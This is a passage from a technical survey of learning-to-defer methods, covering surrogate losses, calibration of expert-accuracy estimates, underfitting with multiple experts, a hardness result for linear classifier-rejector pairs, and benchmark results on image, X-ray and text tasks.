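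Mao and colleagues' bounds for deferral account for the class of models, but they don't remove the difficulty. They include a term called the minimizability gap, which is the lowest average loss that a single model in the class can reach minus the average loss from picking the best model separately for each input. For the four test results, the best single linear model has an average cross-entropy of 0.64, while a model picked for one patient can bring that patient's loss as close to zero as desired, so the gap is 0.64. The cross-entropy bound then limits the error to √(2 × 0.64), or about 1.13, which every error rate satisfies.

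In ordinary classification, the usual convex losses find a perfect linear classifier if one exists. The extra-class loss may fail to find a perfect linear classifier and deferral rule even when such a pair exists, as Mao notes in reviewing later work.

### Results with larger networks

The remaining experiments used neural networks, which can fit the labels far better than a linear model. On CIFAR-10, the 28-layer network classified 90.47% of test images correctly by itself. The simulated experts were the same as in the mixture-loss test. The last column of the table gives results for a system that learns to recognise the expert's classes and defers those images however confident the classifier is.

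| Classes the expert knows | Extra class, α = 1 | Extra class, α = 0.5 | Confidence comparison | Defers the expert's classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.41% | 90.92% | 90.47% | 89.54% |
| 3 | 91.47% | 91.94% | 90.71% | 89.48% |
| 5 | 93.40% | 93.66% | 92.52% | 90.64% |
| 7 | 96.49% | 97.11% | 95.50% | 95.28% |
| 9 | 97.70% | 99.00% | 98.05% | 98.16% |

The consistent version beat the confidence comparison by up to one point for experts who knew between two and seven classes, and was slightly behind for experts who knew one, eight or nine. The version with α = 0.5 beat both for every expert who knew fewer than ten classes. A low α suits these experts because they are perfect on the classes they know and guess on the rest, so deferring whenever they are right is nearly ideal. The figures have no error ranges, so the smallest differences may be noise.

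The extra-class loss had its largest advantage over the confidence comparison when training data were scarce, as in the earlier test with 2,000 images (70.12% against 62.33%). It did better in that test partly because it kept only 36% of the images, while the confidence comparison kept 73%. It was right on 71.5% of the images it kept, against 59% for the confidence comparison. With all 50,000 training images, both methods kept between 71% and 72%, and the extra-class loss was still more accurate on the images it kept (95.4% against 92.5%). The confidence comparison kept roughly the same share of images whatever the amount of training data, although its classifier was much weaker with less.

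The consistent version (α = 1) showed its clearest advantage on CIFAR-100. Each expert was right 94% of the time on the first k classes and guessed on the rest. When k was between 30 and 90, the consistent version was about 1.6 points more accurate on average than the confidence comparison. For other values of k, the two methods were about equally accurate. The consistent version again deferred more often. For example, when the expert knew half the classes, it deferred on 25% of images, compared with 13% for the confidence comparison.

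The earlier CIFAR10H comparison, in which a model filled in the missing annotator answers, also included a third system, which trained on the labels first and then used the annotated images to learn when to defer. Both extra-class systems used α = 1. The table gives the results over ten random splits.

| Method | Team accuracy | Coverage | Classifier, on kept images | Annotator, on deferred images |
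|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class, answers filled in | 96.29% | 51.67% | 99.20% | 93.18% |
| Extra class, two steps | 96.03% | 60.81% | 98.11% | 92.77% |
| Confidence comparison | 95.09% | 79.48% | 96.09% | 90.94% |

The loss did not include the cost of the annotator's time, so it did not penalise deferral itself. A hospital that pays for each reading might prefer the confidence comparison.

The chest X-ray experiment made the methods defer equally often, so their coverage was the same. The task was to detect five conditions in images from CheXpert, a set of over 224,000. A simulated radiologist was more accurate on images that showed a support device, such as a tube, as if the radiologist knew those patients' medical history. To reach a given coverage, the researchers ranked the images by how far the deferral score exceeded the best label score and deferred those at the top.

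They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the team ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. When the radiologist was always right on images with a device and right 70% of the time on the others, the extra-class loss scored higher at every coverage. Its best score was about 0.02 to 0.04 above the confidence comparison's best, depending on the condition. The gap remained when they hid the left part of every image from the model. So deferring more often doesn't explain all of the method's advantage. But they tuned α for each condition, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the consistent version.

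The gain nearly vanished on the hate-speech tweets that Okati and colleagues also used. The simulated expert's accuracy depended on whether a language model classified the tweet as African-American English. The table shows results over five random splits for the extra-class loss at α = 1 and for the confidence comparison. The last column is for a system that knew the expert's accuracy on each kind of tweet.

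| Simulated expert | Extra class | Confidence comparison | Told the expert's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate on both | 93.36% | 93.22% | 93.57% |
| Worse on African-American English | 92.91% | 92.42% | 93.22% |
| Worse on other tweets | 90.42% | 90.60% | 91.09% |

The differences between the two methods are about as large as the variation between splits, and one difference favours the confidence comparison. Even knowing the expert exactly added less than a point, so a better loss could gain little.

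In the same experiment, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often each system flagged harmless tweets in African-American English than other harmless tweets. The difference was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the equally accurate expert. For the teams, it was 0.29 with the extra-class loss and 0.45 with the confidence comparison. Both teams were therefore less fair than the classifier or the expert alone, a difference that team accuracy doesn't measure.

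## Side effects of the extra class: underfitted classifiers and impossible probabilities

A network that exactly minimises the extra-class loss makes the right decision for every case, but training only gets a network near that minimum. Because the labels and deferral share one softmax, a trained network can give impossible estimates of the expert's accuracy, and its classifier can learn the labels less well than it would have without the expert.

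### An expert who is right 150% of the time

At the minimum, the share for deferral is α(x)/(1+α(x)), so anyone can recover the expert's accuracy as

α(x) = q_defer / (1 − q_defer)

A share of 0.5 means the expert is always right. A share of 0.6 gives 1.5, which cannot be a probability. The softmax formula allows any share between 0 and 1, so a trained network can easily produce a share above 0.5.

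*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) gives an example with two equally likely classes and an expert who is always right. The loss is lowest when the network outputs 0.25 for each class and 0.5 for deferring. A network that outputs 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9 also defers, but its output implies an impossible expert accuracy of 9, even though it may seem a more natural description of a useless classifier and a perfect expert.

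The estimate matters if anyone uses it for more than deciding whether to defer. For example, a hospital might want a second reading whenever the radiologist has more than a 20% chance of being wrong.

Verma and Nalisnick trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the other five. The network's estimated probability that the expert was right was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. They rounded those estimates down to 1, which made the expert look infallible on those images. After rounding, the expected calibration error, the average gap between the estimated probability and how often the expert was actually right, was 7.58%.

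Using q_defer itself as the probability was worse, giving a calibration error of 37% when the expert was perfect on seven classes and guessed on the other three. People often correct a classifier's probabilities by rescaling them after training, but Verma and Nalisnick knew of no general way to do this for the estimate derived from q_defer, because that estimate has no upper limit and depends on every score.

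### One yes-or-no question per output

Their solution is a one-vs-all loss, which treats each output as a separate yes-or-no question. The class outputs ask "is this the true label?" and the deferral output asks "will the expert be right?" The logistic function σ(g) = 1/(1+e^(−g)) turns each score into a probability, and the loss for one case is

−log σ(g_Y) − Σ over k≠Y of log(1−σ(g_k)) − 1{M=Y}·log σ(g_defer) − 1{M≠Y}·log(1−σ(g_defer))

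Each score appears only in its own term, so with unlimited data and any function allowed, σ(g_k) approaches the probability of label k, and σ(g_defer) approaches α(x). For the X-ray with class probabilities (0.7, 0.3) and a radiologist who is right 80% of the time, the outputs approach 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8. Taking the action with the highest score is then the best rule, so the loss is Bayes-consistent. It is also convex in the scores.

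In the first CIFAR-10 test, the one-vs-all loss reduced the calibration error from 7.58% to 3.01%. With the expert who was perfect on seven classes, the error fell from 3.32% to 1.68%. Verma and Nalisnick also used HAM10000, a set of 10,015 skin images in seven categories. The expert was another network, which received extra information such as the patient's age and was right 74% of the time. They measured how far the distribution of the expert's predicted error must move to match that of the true error. The distance was 8.0 for the one-vs-all loss and 26.7 for the extra-class loss.

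The one-vs-all system was also slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10, and it did at least as well as the other methods on the hate speech, galaxy and skin lesion tasks. However, Verma and Nalisnick kept the extra-class loss's adjustable weight at 1, although lower values had often given higher accuracy. The comparison therefore doesn't show that one-vs-all beats a tuned extra-class loss.

One drawback of one-vs-all training is that the class probabilities need not add up to one before training reaches the minimum. Suppose the three class outputs are 0.77, 0.73 and 0.69, and the expert's is 0.70. The system keeps the case because 0.77 is higher than 0.70, even though three such similar class outputs plainly indicate uncertainty about the label. A softmax over the scores behind those class outputs gives 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, all below 0.70, so the system would defer. Verma and Nalisnick also warn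 that one-vs-all training may do badly when data are scarce or some classes are very rare.

Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, kept a softmax for the classes and changed only the expert's estimate. Write B for the sum of e^(g_k) over all classes except the one with the highest score. Their asymmetric softmax uses

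probability of the top class = e^(g_top) / (e^(g_top) + B)

probability that the expert is right = e^(g_defer) / (e^(g_defer) + B)

Both values stay between 0 and 1. Because they have the same form and the same B, the expert's probability is the higher of the two exactly when the deferral score is the higher of the two scores. The loss is cross-entropy on the label plus a yes-or-no loss on whether the expert was right, and minimising it recovers the true probabilities of both. But the expert's estimate still depends on the class scores through B, so an error in that estimate also changes the class scores during training.

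### What a correct expert does to the true class

In ordinary cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to the true class's score is q_Y − 1, where q_Y is the true class's share of the probability. This slope is always negative, so training keeps raising the score. With the extra-class loss, the slope becomes 2q_Y − 1 whenever the expert is right. If q_Y is already 0.7, the slope is +0.4 and training lowers the score. The ideal q_Y is 0.5 when the expert is right and 1 when the expert is wrong, even if the two images look almost the same.

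At the exact minimum of the loss, the classes keep their order, but the gaps between their shares shrink. With a perfect expert, class probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 become shares of 0.25 and 0.20. An error of 0.03 in each share could reverse the order of the two classes, though the same error in the original probabilities could not.

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, were the first to identify underfitting with a single expert, according to *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*. They corrected it after training by holding the classifier fixed and fitting the deferral rule to it. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses*, instead changed the training loss. They showed that a fee for consulting the expert makes a consistent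 loss behave like label smoothing, where the training target gives some probability to wrong labels.

Mozannar and Sontag's general formula shows how large this effect can be. It weights each action by the difference between the largest penalty and that action's penalty. Suppose the fee for deferring is 0.1 and the expert is wrong, so deferring has a penalty of 1.1. The true label then has a weight of 1.1, and every wrong label has a weight of 0.1.

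| Number of classes | Ideal share for the true label, no fee | Ideal share, fee of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 55% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% |

The fee adds 0.1 to the weight of every label, so it doesn't help the classifier choose between them. But with 100 classes, the 99 wrong labels together have nine times the weight of the true one.

### Every correct expert adds to the weight

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, studied what happens when the system can choose among several experts. In the extra-class loss, every expert who is right then adds a term. Let v_i be 1 for the true label and for each correct expert, and 0 for every other action. Let V be the sum of these weights, which is one plus the number of correct experts. The loss for one case is

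−Σ v_i·log q_i = V·log(Σ e^(g_k)) − Σ v_i·g_i

The slope of log(Σ e^(g_k)) with respect to g_i is q_i, so the slope of the whole loss is

V·q_i − v_i

This is V times the slope of an ordinary cross-entropy whose target gives 1/V to the true label and 1/V to each correct expert. If four experts are right, V is 5, and training lowers the true label's score once its share is above 0.2. The case also counts five times as much as one every expert gets wrong. Training therefore gives the most weight to cases that many experts can handle, where the team needs the classifier least.

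If a class has a probability of 0.9 and one expert is right 90% of the time, the class's share at the minimum is 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47. With three more experts who are also right 90% of the time, the shares have to cover a total weight of 1 + 4 × 0.9 = 4.6, so the class's share falls to 0.9/4.6, or about 0.20. It would fall just as far if the same radiologist were listed four times. The best decision doesn't change in either case, since answering and deferring each still give a 10% chance of error.

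Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues proved that a version of this competition also occurs with a wider family of softmax-based losses, although the multiplier is exactly V only for cross-entropy. V also multiplies the loss's curvature, which limits how large a training step can safely be. In linear models they trained, the largest curvature averaged 0.82 with one expert and 1.12 with 32, far below the upper bound of 16.5 for 32 correct experts.

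Having several experts also makes the probability problem worse. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* estimates the probability that expert j is correct by dividing that expert's share by one minus the shares of all the experts. Suppose two experts are right 80% and 50% of the time. When the loss is minimised, their shares are 0.35 and 0.22, which leaves 0.43 for the classes. If the network mistakenly moves 0.10 from the classes to the second expert, the estimate for the first rises from 80% to 104%, even though the first expert's share hasn't changed. One-vs-all estimates don't affect each other this way, though the paper reports trade-offs between the two losses in practice.

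With the asymmetric softmax, errors in the estimates for the experts add up in the class scores. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues give an example with three classes and four experts, in which these estimates are too high by a total of 0.8. The slope for one wrong class changes from +0.25 to −0.15, so training raises that class's score.

### Rewarding one expert starves the others

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) reported in *When More Experts Hurt* that even redundant experts can cause underfitting. Their correction, PiCCE, rewards only the correct expert whose score is already highest on each case, so V is never more than 2.

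The other correct experts now count as wrong actions. Suppose a generalist and a specialist are both right, with shares of 0.30 and 0.20. The slope for the generalist is 2 × 0.30 − 1 = −0.40, so training raises its score. The slope for the specialist is 2 × 0.20 = +0.40, so training lowers its score. The generalist's lead grows, making it more likely to be rewarded next time. A small difference at the start can therefore decide which expert the system learns to use.

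Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues tested this with simulated data in which 15% of cases were rare. On the rare cases, the specialist was right 75% of the time, while the generalist and the best classifier were each right 60% of the time. On the rest, the best classifier was right 90% of the time and neither expert was useful. The generalist was also right on most of the rare cases that the specialist got right. PiCCE was sure to reward the specialist only on the rare cases that the specialist alone got right, which made up just 3% of all cases.

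In five runs, PiCCE never sent a rare case to the specialist. Its team accuracy was 84.3%, slightly below the 85.5% that a perfect classifier with no experts would reach. The one-vs-all loss, the asymmetric softmax and the loss that Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues proposed all reached 87.5%, close to the best possible 87.75%. The ordinary extra-class loss deferred 87% of all cases and reached only 55.4%.

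### Separating the classes from the experts

Their decoupled loss combines a softmax over the classes alone with a separate yes-or-no output for each expert. Write p_k for the class probabilities, u_j for the estimated chance that expert j is right, and t_j for 1 if expert j was right and 0 otherwise. With J experts, the loss is

−log p_Y − (λ/J)·Σ [ t_j·log u_j + (1−t_j)·log(1−u_j) ]

The setting λ is the total weight on the experts. The system defers to the expert with the highest u_j if that u_j is larger than the highest p_k.

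The slope for a class score is p_k − 1{k=Y}, as in ordinary classification, no matter how many experts are right. The slope for expert j's score is (λ/J)·(u_j − t_j), so training raises the score of every correct expert. In the example with four equally good experts, the targets for the true class and for each expert all stay at 0.9. Unlike the one-vs-all loss, this loss also keeps the class probabilities adding up to one throughout training.

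The decoupled loss is Bayes-consistent. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues proved that the team's excess error is at most max(√2, √(2J/λ)) times the square root of the excess surrogate loss, where J is the number of experts. This multiplier doesn't grow with J if λ/J stays fixed. But with λ = 1 and 32 experts it is 8, nearly the same as the extra-class loss's multiplier of √(2(J+1)), which is about 8.1. The bound therefore doesn't explain why the decoupled loss does better in experiments with a fixed λ.

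One experiment used CIFAR-10 and simulated experts with accuracies of 70%, 69%, 68% and so on. A network without experts classified about 91% of images correctly, so the experts could help on only a few of them. The table gives averages over four runs.

| Loss | Team, 8 experts | Team, 32 experts | Classifier alone, 8 experts | Classifier alone, 32 experts | Coverage, 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
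| Decoupled | 91.8% | 91.9% | 90.9% | 90.8% | 95.7% |
| One-vs-all | 90.1% | 88.0% | 87.5% | 84.4% | 79.8% |
| PiCCE | 85.8% | 85.9% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 63.6% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 78.3% | 83.1% | 68.0% | 48.4% |
| Extra class | 81.5% | 71.2% | 90.2% | 87.2% | 30.5% |

Underfitting explains only part of the drop in accuracy with the extra-class loss. With 32 experts, the classifier trained on this loss was 3.6 points less accurate than the network without experts, but the classifier and experts together were almost 20 points less accurate. The system deferred about 70% of the images, and even the best expert was right on only 70%.

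The comparison with one-vs-all is less clear because that loss gives every expert a weight of 1. With 32 experts, their total weight was 64 times the total of λ = 0.5 in the decoupled loss. In both systems the class and expert outputs shared one network, so some of the difference may come from how much of that network's training went into predicting the experts.

### The 36 matched comparisons

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They simulated eight specialists, each right 90% of the time on its own classes and 10% on the others, then copied the whole group to make panels of 16 and 32 without adding information. They compared the decoupled and extra-class losses across three panel sizes, three network designs and four random seeds, giving 36 paired comparisons.

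The decoupled loss had the higher team accuracy in all 36 pairs. Its averages ranged from 95.4% to 95.9%, against 92.5% to 93.5% for the extra-class loss. The classifiers alone differed less, at 91.1% to 92.0% with the decoupled loss and 90.0% to 91.0% with the extra-class loss. The decoupled loss still led by 2.2 to 2.5 points in a design with entirely separate networks for the classes and the experts, so its advantage doesn't depend on sharing a network. The pairs reuse the same data, so they are not 36 independent tests, and Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues don't treat them as such.

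They also measured how the two parts of each loss affected a shared network at the start of training. For the extra-class loss, the gradient from the expert part was about three times as large as the one from the class part and pointed largely in the opposite direction. For the decoupled loss, it was less than half as large and almost perpendicular. This supports the idea that the experts' terms interfere with learning the labels, though the measurement covers only the start of training.

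The 36 pairs don't include one-vs-all. In a separate test with the eight original specialists, one-vs-all reached 95.4% and the decoupled loss 95.9%. The gap widened when the experts charged fees. At the highest fees, the total of errors and fees was 0.082 for the decoupled loss, 0.084 for a classifier that never deferred, and 0.099 for one-vs-all.

With real human answers, the differences between methods were small. On CIFAR10H, the decoupled loss led the next best method by 0.15 to 0.33 points, while its accuracy varied by almost 0.4 points between random selections of the annotators' answers. The extra-class loss's classifier averaged 74% accuracy in an early set of runs with 20 annotators, which suggested that so many annotators could ruin it, but its accuracy never fell below 88.5% in 45 later runs. The person behind "expert 1" changed from image to image, so the test couldn't show whether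 a system learns one person's strengths.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues state several limits. Their analysis assumes that the training data contain every expert's answer and that the experts don't change after training. The consistency result allows any function, so it doesn't show that a finite network will reach the minimum. The class and expert outputs can still interfere with each other if they share a network. The controlled results also depend on the particular experts and training methods.

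### What remains with one human expert

A single radiologist is enough to cause the impossible probabilities, and Verma and Nalisnick's experiments all used one expert. The split target and the smoothing from fees also occur with one expert, but V is never more than 2. With the asymmetric softmax, errors about the expert can still affect the class scores. In linear models, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues measured this link at 0.12 with one expert and 0.48 with 17. Starvation occurs only when at least two experts are right on the same case. With one expert, PiCCE is identical to the extra-class loss.

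If the decoupled loss uses separate networks for the classes and one expert, it becomes the staged confidence comparison described earlier. Mozannar and Sontag found that, with one expert, the consistent extra-class loss was usually slightly better than that method. On Fashion-MNIST, with eight or more experts, the separate-network version beat the extra-class loss by more than two points. The two comparisons used different datasets and networks, but the reversal fits the theory that the extra-class loss's problems worsen as experts are added.

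Like the confidence comparison, the decoupled loss can do poorly with limited models, because its class term is ordinary cross-entropy on every case. In the clinic with two patient groups, suppose the linear classifier uses only the two test results and the expert's output uses only the group. When the tests disagree, the classifier follows the first test and gives its prediction a probability of 60%. The system correctly defers those patients in group A to the doctor. In group B, where the doctor only guesses, it keeps them and misdiagnoses them all. The team's accuracy is 78.5%, compared with 97% for the best pair.

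## A perfect linear pair that training misses: a hardness proof and the losses built in reply

In the clinic, several training methods miss a pair of linear models that would be correct for 97% of patients. A better loss function can't fully solve this problem. In 2023 Mozannar and colleagues proved that when the classifier and the rejector are both linear, no fast algorithm is guaranteed to find a good pair, even if a perfect one exists.

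With two labels, a linear classifier divides the cases with a straight boundary, and each side of the boundary is a half-space. Without deferral, linear programming can find a perfect linear classifier, if one exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. This works because the requirement that a training case fall on the correct side is a linear inequality in the classifier's weights.

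With deferral, if the expert is wrong on a case, the rejector must keep it and the classifier must get it right, which gives two inequalities. If the expert is right, either the rejector must defer the case or the classifier must get it right, and a linear program cannot express this "or". One could instead try every way a linear rejector can split the training cases and solve a linear program for each split. For 1,000 cases, there are at most about a million splits with two features, but there can be more than 10^57 with 30.

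The theorem shows that this difficulty is fundamental. Even when some pair of half-spaces makes no errors, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair with an error rate of 1/2 − ε or less, for any small ε above zero, unless NP = RP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast algorithm can solve by making random choices, with a limited chance of missing a "yes". Most computer scientists doubt that RP contains every problem in NP.

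A system can achieve an error rate of at most one half by keeping every case and always giving the more common label. In the worst case, a fast algorithm can't do noticeably better than one half, even when a perfect pair exists.

### An expert who always answers "healthy"

The proof turns an older problem into a deferral problem. Suppose patients have a disease only when two scores, each a weighted sum of test results, both exceed their cut-offs. The sick patients then lie in the overlap of two half-spaces. The expert is a doctor who always answers "healthy". The classifier uses the first score, and the rejector defers patients whose second score is low.

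| First score | Second score | Truth | Who decides | Team's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Sick | Classifier | Sick |
| Low | High | Healthy | Classifier | Healthy |
| High | Low | Healthy | Doctor | Healthy |
| Low | Low | Healthy | Doctor | Healthy |

The team answers "sick" only when the rejector keeps the patient and the classifier answers "sick". Each classifier-rejector pair therefore corresponds to the overlap of two half-spaces, with the same error rate. A fast algorithm for deferral would also be a fast algorithm for learning such overlaps from labelled examples.

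Blum and Rivest proved in 1988 that finding a perfect overlap is NP-hard. In 2011 Khot and Saket proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can do even slightly better than chance unless NP = RP. Their result also covers algorithms that can combine any fixed number of half-spaces, so adding a few more straight boundaries to the classifier or the rejector would not help.

The theorem shows that deferral makes the problem hard even when a perfect pair exists. But it concerns worst-case data with no limit on the number of features, so it doesn't predict how hard a typical hospital's data would be. Mozannar and colleagues also proved a hardness result for data with no perfect pair, using an expert who is always wrong. Deferring never helps in that case, so the difficulty comes not from deferral but from ordinary linear classification with some wrong labels, which was already known to be hard.

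### Two easier versions of the problem

Rejection with a fixed penalty above zero avoids this difficulty. A perfect pair then requires a classifier that is perfect on its own, and linear programming can find one. A convex loss can therefore be realizable-consistent for rejection without contradicting the hardness theorem, whose proof relies on an expert who is right on some cases and wrong on others.

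Fixing the classifier also makes the problem easier. In *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) give a two-stage loss for a rejector with score s(x), which defers when the score is zero or higher:

1{h(x)≠Y}·log(1+e^(−s(x))) + 1{M≠Y}·log(1+e^(s(x)))

This loss is convex in s and realizable-consistent, even though it counts the expert's mistakes. The rejector has to defer the cases that only the expert gets right and keep those that only the classifier gets right, which is an ordinary separation problem. The guarantee applies only if some rejector is perfect for that classifier, and the clinic's staged classifier has none.

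### An exact search

Mozannar and colleagues also showed how to minimise the team's training error exactly with a mixed-integer linear program. This is a linear program in which some variables must be 0 or 1. For training case i, let r_i be 1 if the rejector defers it, t_i be 1 if the classifier gets it wrong, and φ_i be the charge for the classifier's mistake. The program minimises

Σ [ φ_i + r_i·1{M_i≠Y_i} ]

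subject to φ_i ≥ t_i − r_i and φ_i ≥ 0. The difference t_i − r_i equals 1 only when the classifier is wrong on a case it keeps. Minimising pushes φ_i down to 1 in that situation and to 0 in every other, so the program gets the effect of the product (1−r_i)·t_i without multiplying two variables.

Other inequalities connect these variables to the models. With labels of +1 and −1 and classifier weights w, one of them is

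K·t_i ≥ γ − Y_i·(w·x_i)

If the classifier is wrong, the right-hand side is positive, so t_i must be 1. K is large enough that t_i = 1 always satisfies the inequality, and γ is a small positive margin. Two similar inequalities make r_i agree with the rejector's weights. They also need a positive margin, because otherwise a rejector with all weights at zero would satisfy them for any r_i.

With 1,000 training cases, the program has 2,000 variables that must be 0 or 1. Commercial solvers can rule out many combinations without trying each one. Running time still rises with the number of cases, though, and is the method's main bottleneck. On artificial data with a perfect pair, the solver always reached zero training error, so those problems were easier than the worst case.

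The program also works when no perfect pair exists, and it accepts extra linear conditions. For example, a hospital could limit the share of patients it defers, or require equal training error rates for two groups of patients.

The method works only for linear models, and a pair with the lowest training error may still do badly on new patients. Mozannar and colleagues bound how much higher the error rate can be on new cases than on the training cases, but the bound is loose. With 30 features, weights no larger than 1, 1,000 training cases and an expert who is wrong on a quarter of them, it is about 11, although no error rate can exceed 1.

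### A loss that accepts either right answer

For larger datasets and neural networks, Mozannar and colleagues proposed a new loss, the RealizableSurrogate. Like the extra-class loss, it uses one softmax over the K labels and deferral. Its value for one case is

−2·log( q_Y + 1{M=Y}·q_defer )

The quantity in brackets is the chance that the system would be right if it picked an action at random according to its shares. The mixture loss of Madras and colleagues averages separate losses for the classifier and the expert, whereas this loss adds their chances of being right and then takes the logarithm.

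If the expert is wrong, the loss is twice the ordinary cross-entropy with one extra class. If the expert is right, the loss depends only on the sum of the two shares. The table compares this loss with the extra-class loss for a case the expert gets right, using natural logarithms.

| Share for the true label | Share for deferral | Extra-class loss | RealizableSurrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 3.10 | 0.10 |
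| 0.475 | 0.475 | 1.49 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 3.10 | 0.10 |

The extra-class loss is lowest at an even split, so it penalises a system that confidently defers to an expert who is right. The new loss is the same in all three rows, so the classifier doesn't have to fit cases that the expert will handle.

Mozannar and colleagues used an example with four regions to prove that the extra-class loss isn't realizable-consistent. Here is their example as four kinds of X-ray.

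| Kind | Share of X-rays | Diagnosis | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37.5% | Healthy | Right |
| B | 25% | Pneumonia | Wrong |
| C | 12.5% | Healthy | Wrong |
| D | 25% | Collapsed lung | Wrong |

The model may raise each action's score on only one kind of X-ray, and by the same amount for all four actions. The perfect choice is to defer A and predict "pneumonia" for B, "healthy" for C and "collapsed lung" for D, but the extra-class loss then can't go below about 1.22. If the model predicts "healthy" for A instead, the loss can fall to about 0.69, but the system has to guess on C. Minimising the extra-class loss therefore favours a classifier that duplicates the radiologist's work. The RealizableSurrogate loss can get as close to zero as desired with the perfect choice, but no lower than about 0.35 with the other.

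The proof that the new loss is realizable-consistent resembles the one for the mixture loss. Multiplying all of a perfect system's scores by a growing number brings the loss towards zero. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is at least 1 whenever the team makes an error. For example, if the expert is right but the system gives a wrong label, that label has the highest share, so the other two shares add up to at most two thirds and the loss is at least 1.17. A system with a loss of zero therefore makes no errors.

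### Why the loss is not convex

Suppose there are two labels, the expert is right, and the wrong label has a score of 0. The loss is about 0.013 when the true label scores 5 and deferral scores −5, and also when those two scores are swapped. Halfway between, both scores are 0 and the loss is 0.81, so the loss isn't convex. When the expert is right, it also isn't convex in each score separately, though Mozannar and colleagues describe it that way. As the true label's score falls, the loss rises and then levels off at a value set by the other scores, which a convex function can't do.

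The hardness theorem explains why this property is hard to avoid. Suppose that, with linear models, minimising a loss led to a perfect pair whenever one existed, and a computer could do this in polynomial time. That would be an algorithm that the theorem rules out unless NP = RP, whether or not the loss is convex. Computers can minimise the usual convex losses in polynomial time when the models are linear, so none of those losses can guarantee a perfect pair whenever one exists unless NP = RP.

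The theorem is about pairs of half-spaces, while these losses compare three linear scores, but this makes little difference. To reproduce any pair of half-spaces with weights w and v, we can score the two labels w·x and −w·x and score deferral as a large multiple of v·x, as long as no case is too close to the rejector's boundary. Khot and Saket's result also covers three linear scores, because they amount to a fixed number of half-spaces.

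The problem is still hard with a nonconvex loss. The loss has its minimum in the right place, but gradient descent may not reach it. In the linear experiments with a perfect pair, gradient descent did reach zero training error, but Mozannar and colleagues left open what conditions guarantee this.

### Artificial data and recorded human answers

On artificial data with 30 features and a perfect linear pair, both the exact method and the new loss came close to zero error on new cases. Mozannar and colleagues write that no other method did. However, in their summary of results on data with a perfect pair, the new loss was 97.9% accurate, slightly behind the mixture loss.

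They then made a perfect pair impossible by replacing 10% of the labels on the classifier's side of the boundary with random ones and giving the expert a 10% error rate on the other side. With 1,000 training cases, the error rates on new cases were:

| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 7.5% |
| Exact method | 11.2% |
| RealizableSurrogate | 17.8% |
| Extra-class loss, the best earlier method | 21.4% |

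The new loss closed only about a quarter of the gap between the extra-class loss and the best possible result, while the exact method closed almost three quarters. This suggests that the remaining error came more from the choice of loss and the difficulty of minimising it than from the small training set.

The benchmark also included five datasets with recorded human answers. For these, Mozannar and colleagues used a weighted average of the new loss and ordinary cross-entropy over the labels, so that the classifier could also learn from deferred cases. Unlike the new loss alone, this average is not realizable-consistent. They tuned the weight and the cut-off for deferral on held-out data. The table gives the combined accuracy of the classifier and the human. The confidence cut-off in the last column defers whenever the classifier is unsure, without predicting whether the human will be right.

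| Task | New loss, weighted | Extra class | One-vs-all | Confidence comparison | Confidence cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 67.0% | 66.8% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 67.8% |
| CIFAR-10H | 96.9% | 96.0% | 96.3% | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| Hate speech | 92.4% | 91.3% | 91.9% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 80 | 91.2% | 90.8% | 90.9% | 90.8% | 91.0% |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 95 | 86.5% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 87.5% |
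| ImageNet-16H, noise 110 | 80.2% | 79.1% | 79.1% | 79.2% | 80.9% |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 125 | 75.5% | 70.7% | 73.2% | 74.3% | 75.6% |
| Chest X-rays, pneumothorax | 97.6% | 96.3% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | 91.3% | 90.8% | 90.6% | 90.5% | 89.9% |

The new loss beat the extra-class loss on eight of the nine tasks, but it had the highest accuracy on only three. The confidence cut-off was best on four, even though it doesn't model the human. Most differences were small, and so were the test sets. Each run on ImageNet-16H, a set of distorted photographs in 16 classes, tested about 240 of its roughly 1,200 images, so one percentage point is two or three images. On two further chest X-ray tasks, no method beat the human alone, and the new method deferred to the human.

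Mozannar and colleagues advise trying the confidence comparison first. They recommend the exact method when data are limited and linear models are suitable, and the new loss more widely, especially for small models. The results support this advice better for small models than for the pretrained networks used on most of the real images.

### The proof of Bayes-consistency

Mozannar and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that their loss is Bayes-consistent. In 2024 Mao, Mohri and Zhong published a proof that it is. Later work, including *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (Liu, Regol and colleagues, 2026), treats the question as settled.

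The proof begins by rewriting the deferral loss. If a is the action the system chooses, the loss on one case is

1{M≠Y}·1{a≠Y} + 1{M=Y}·1{a≠Y and a≠defer}

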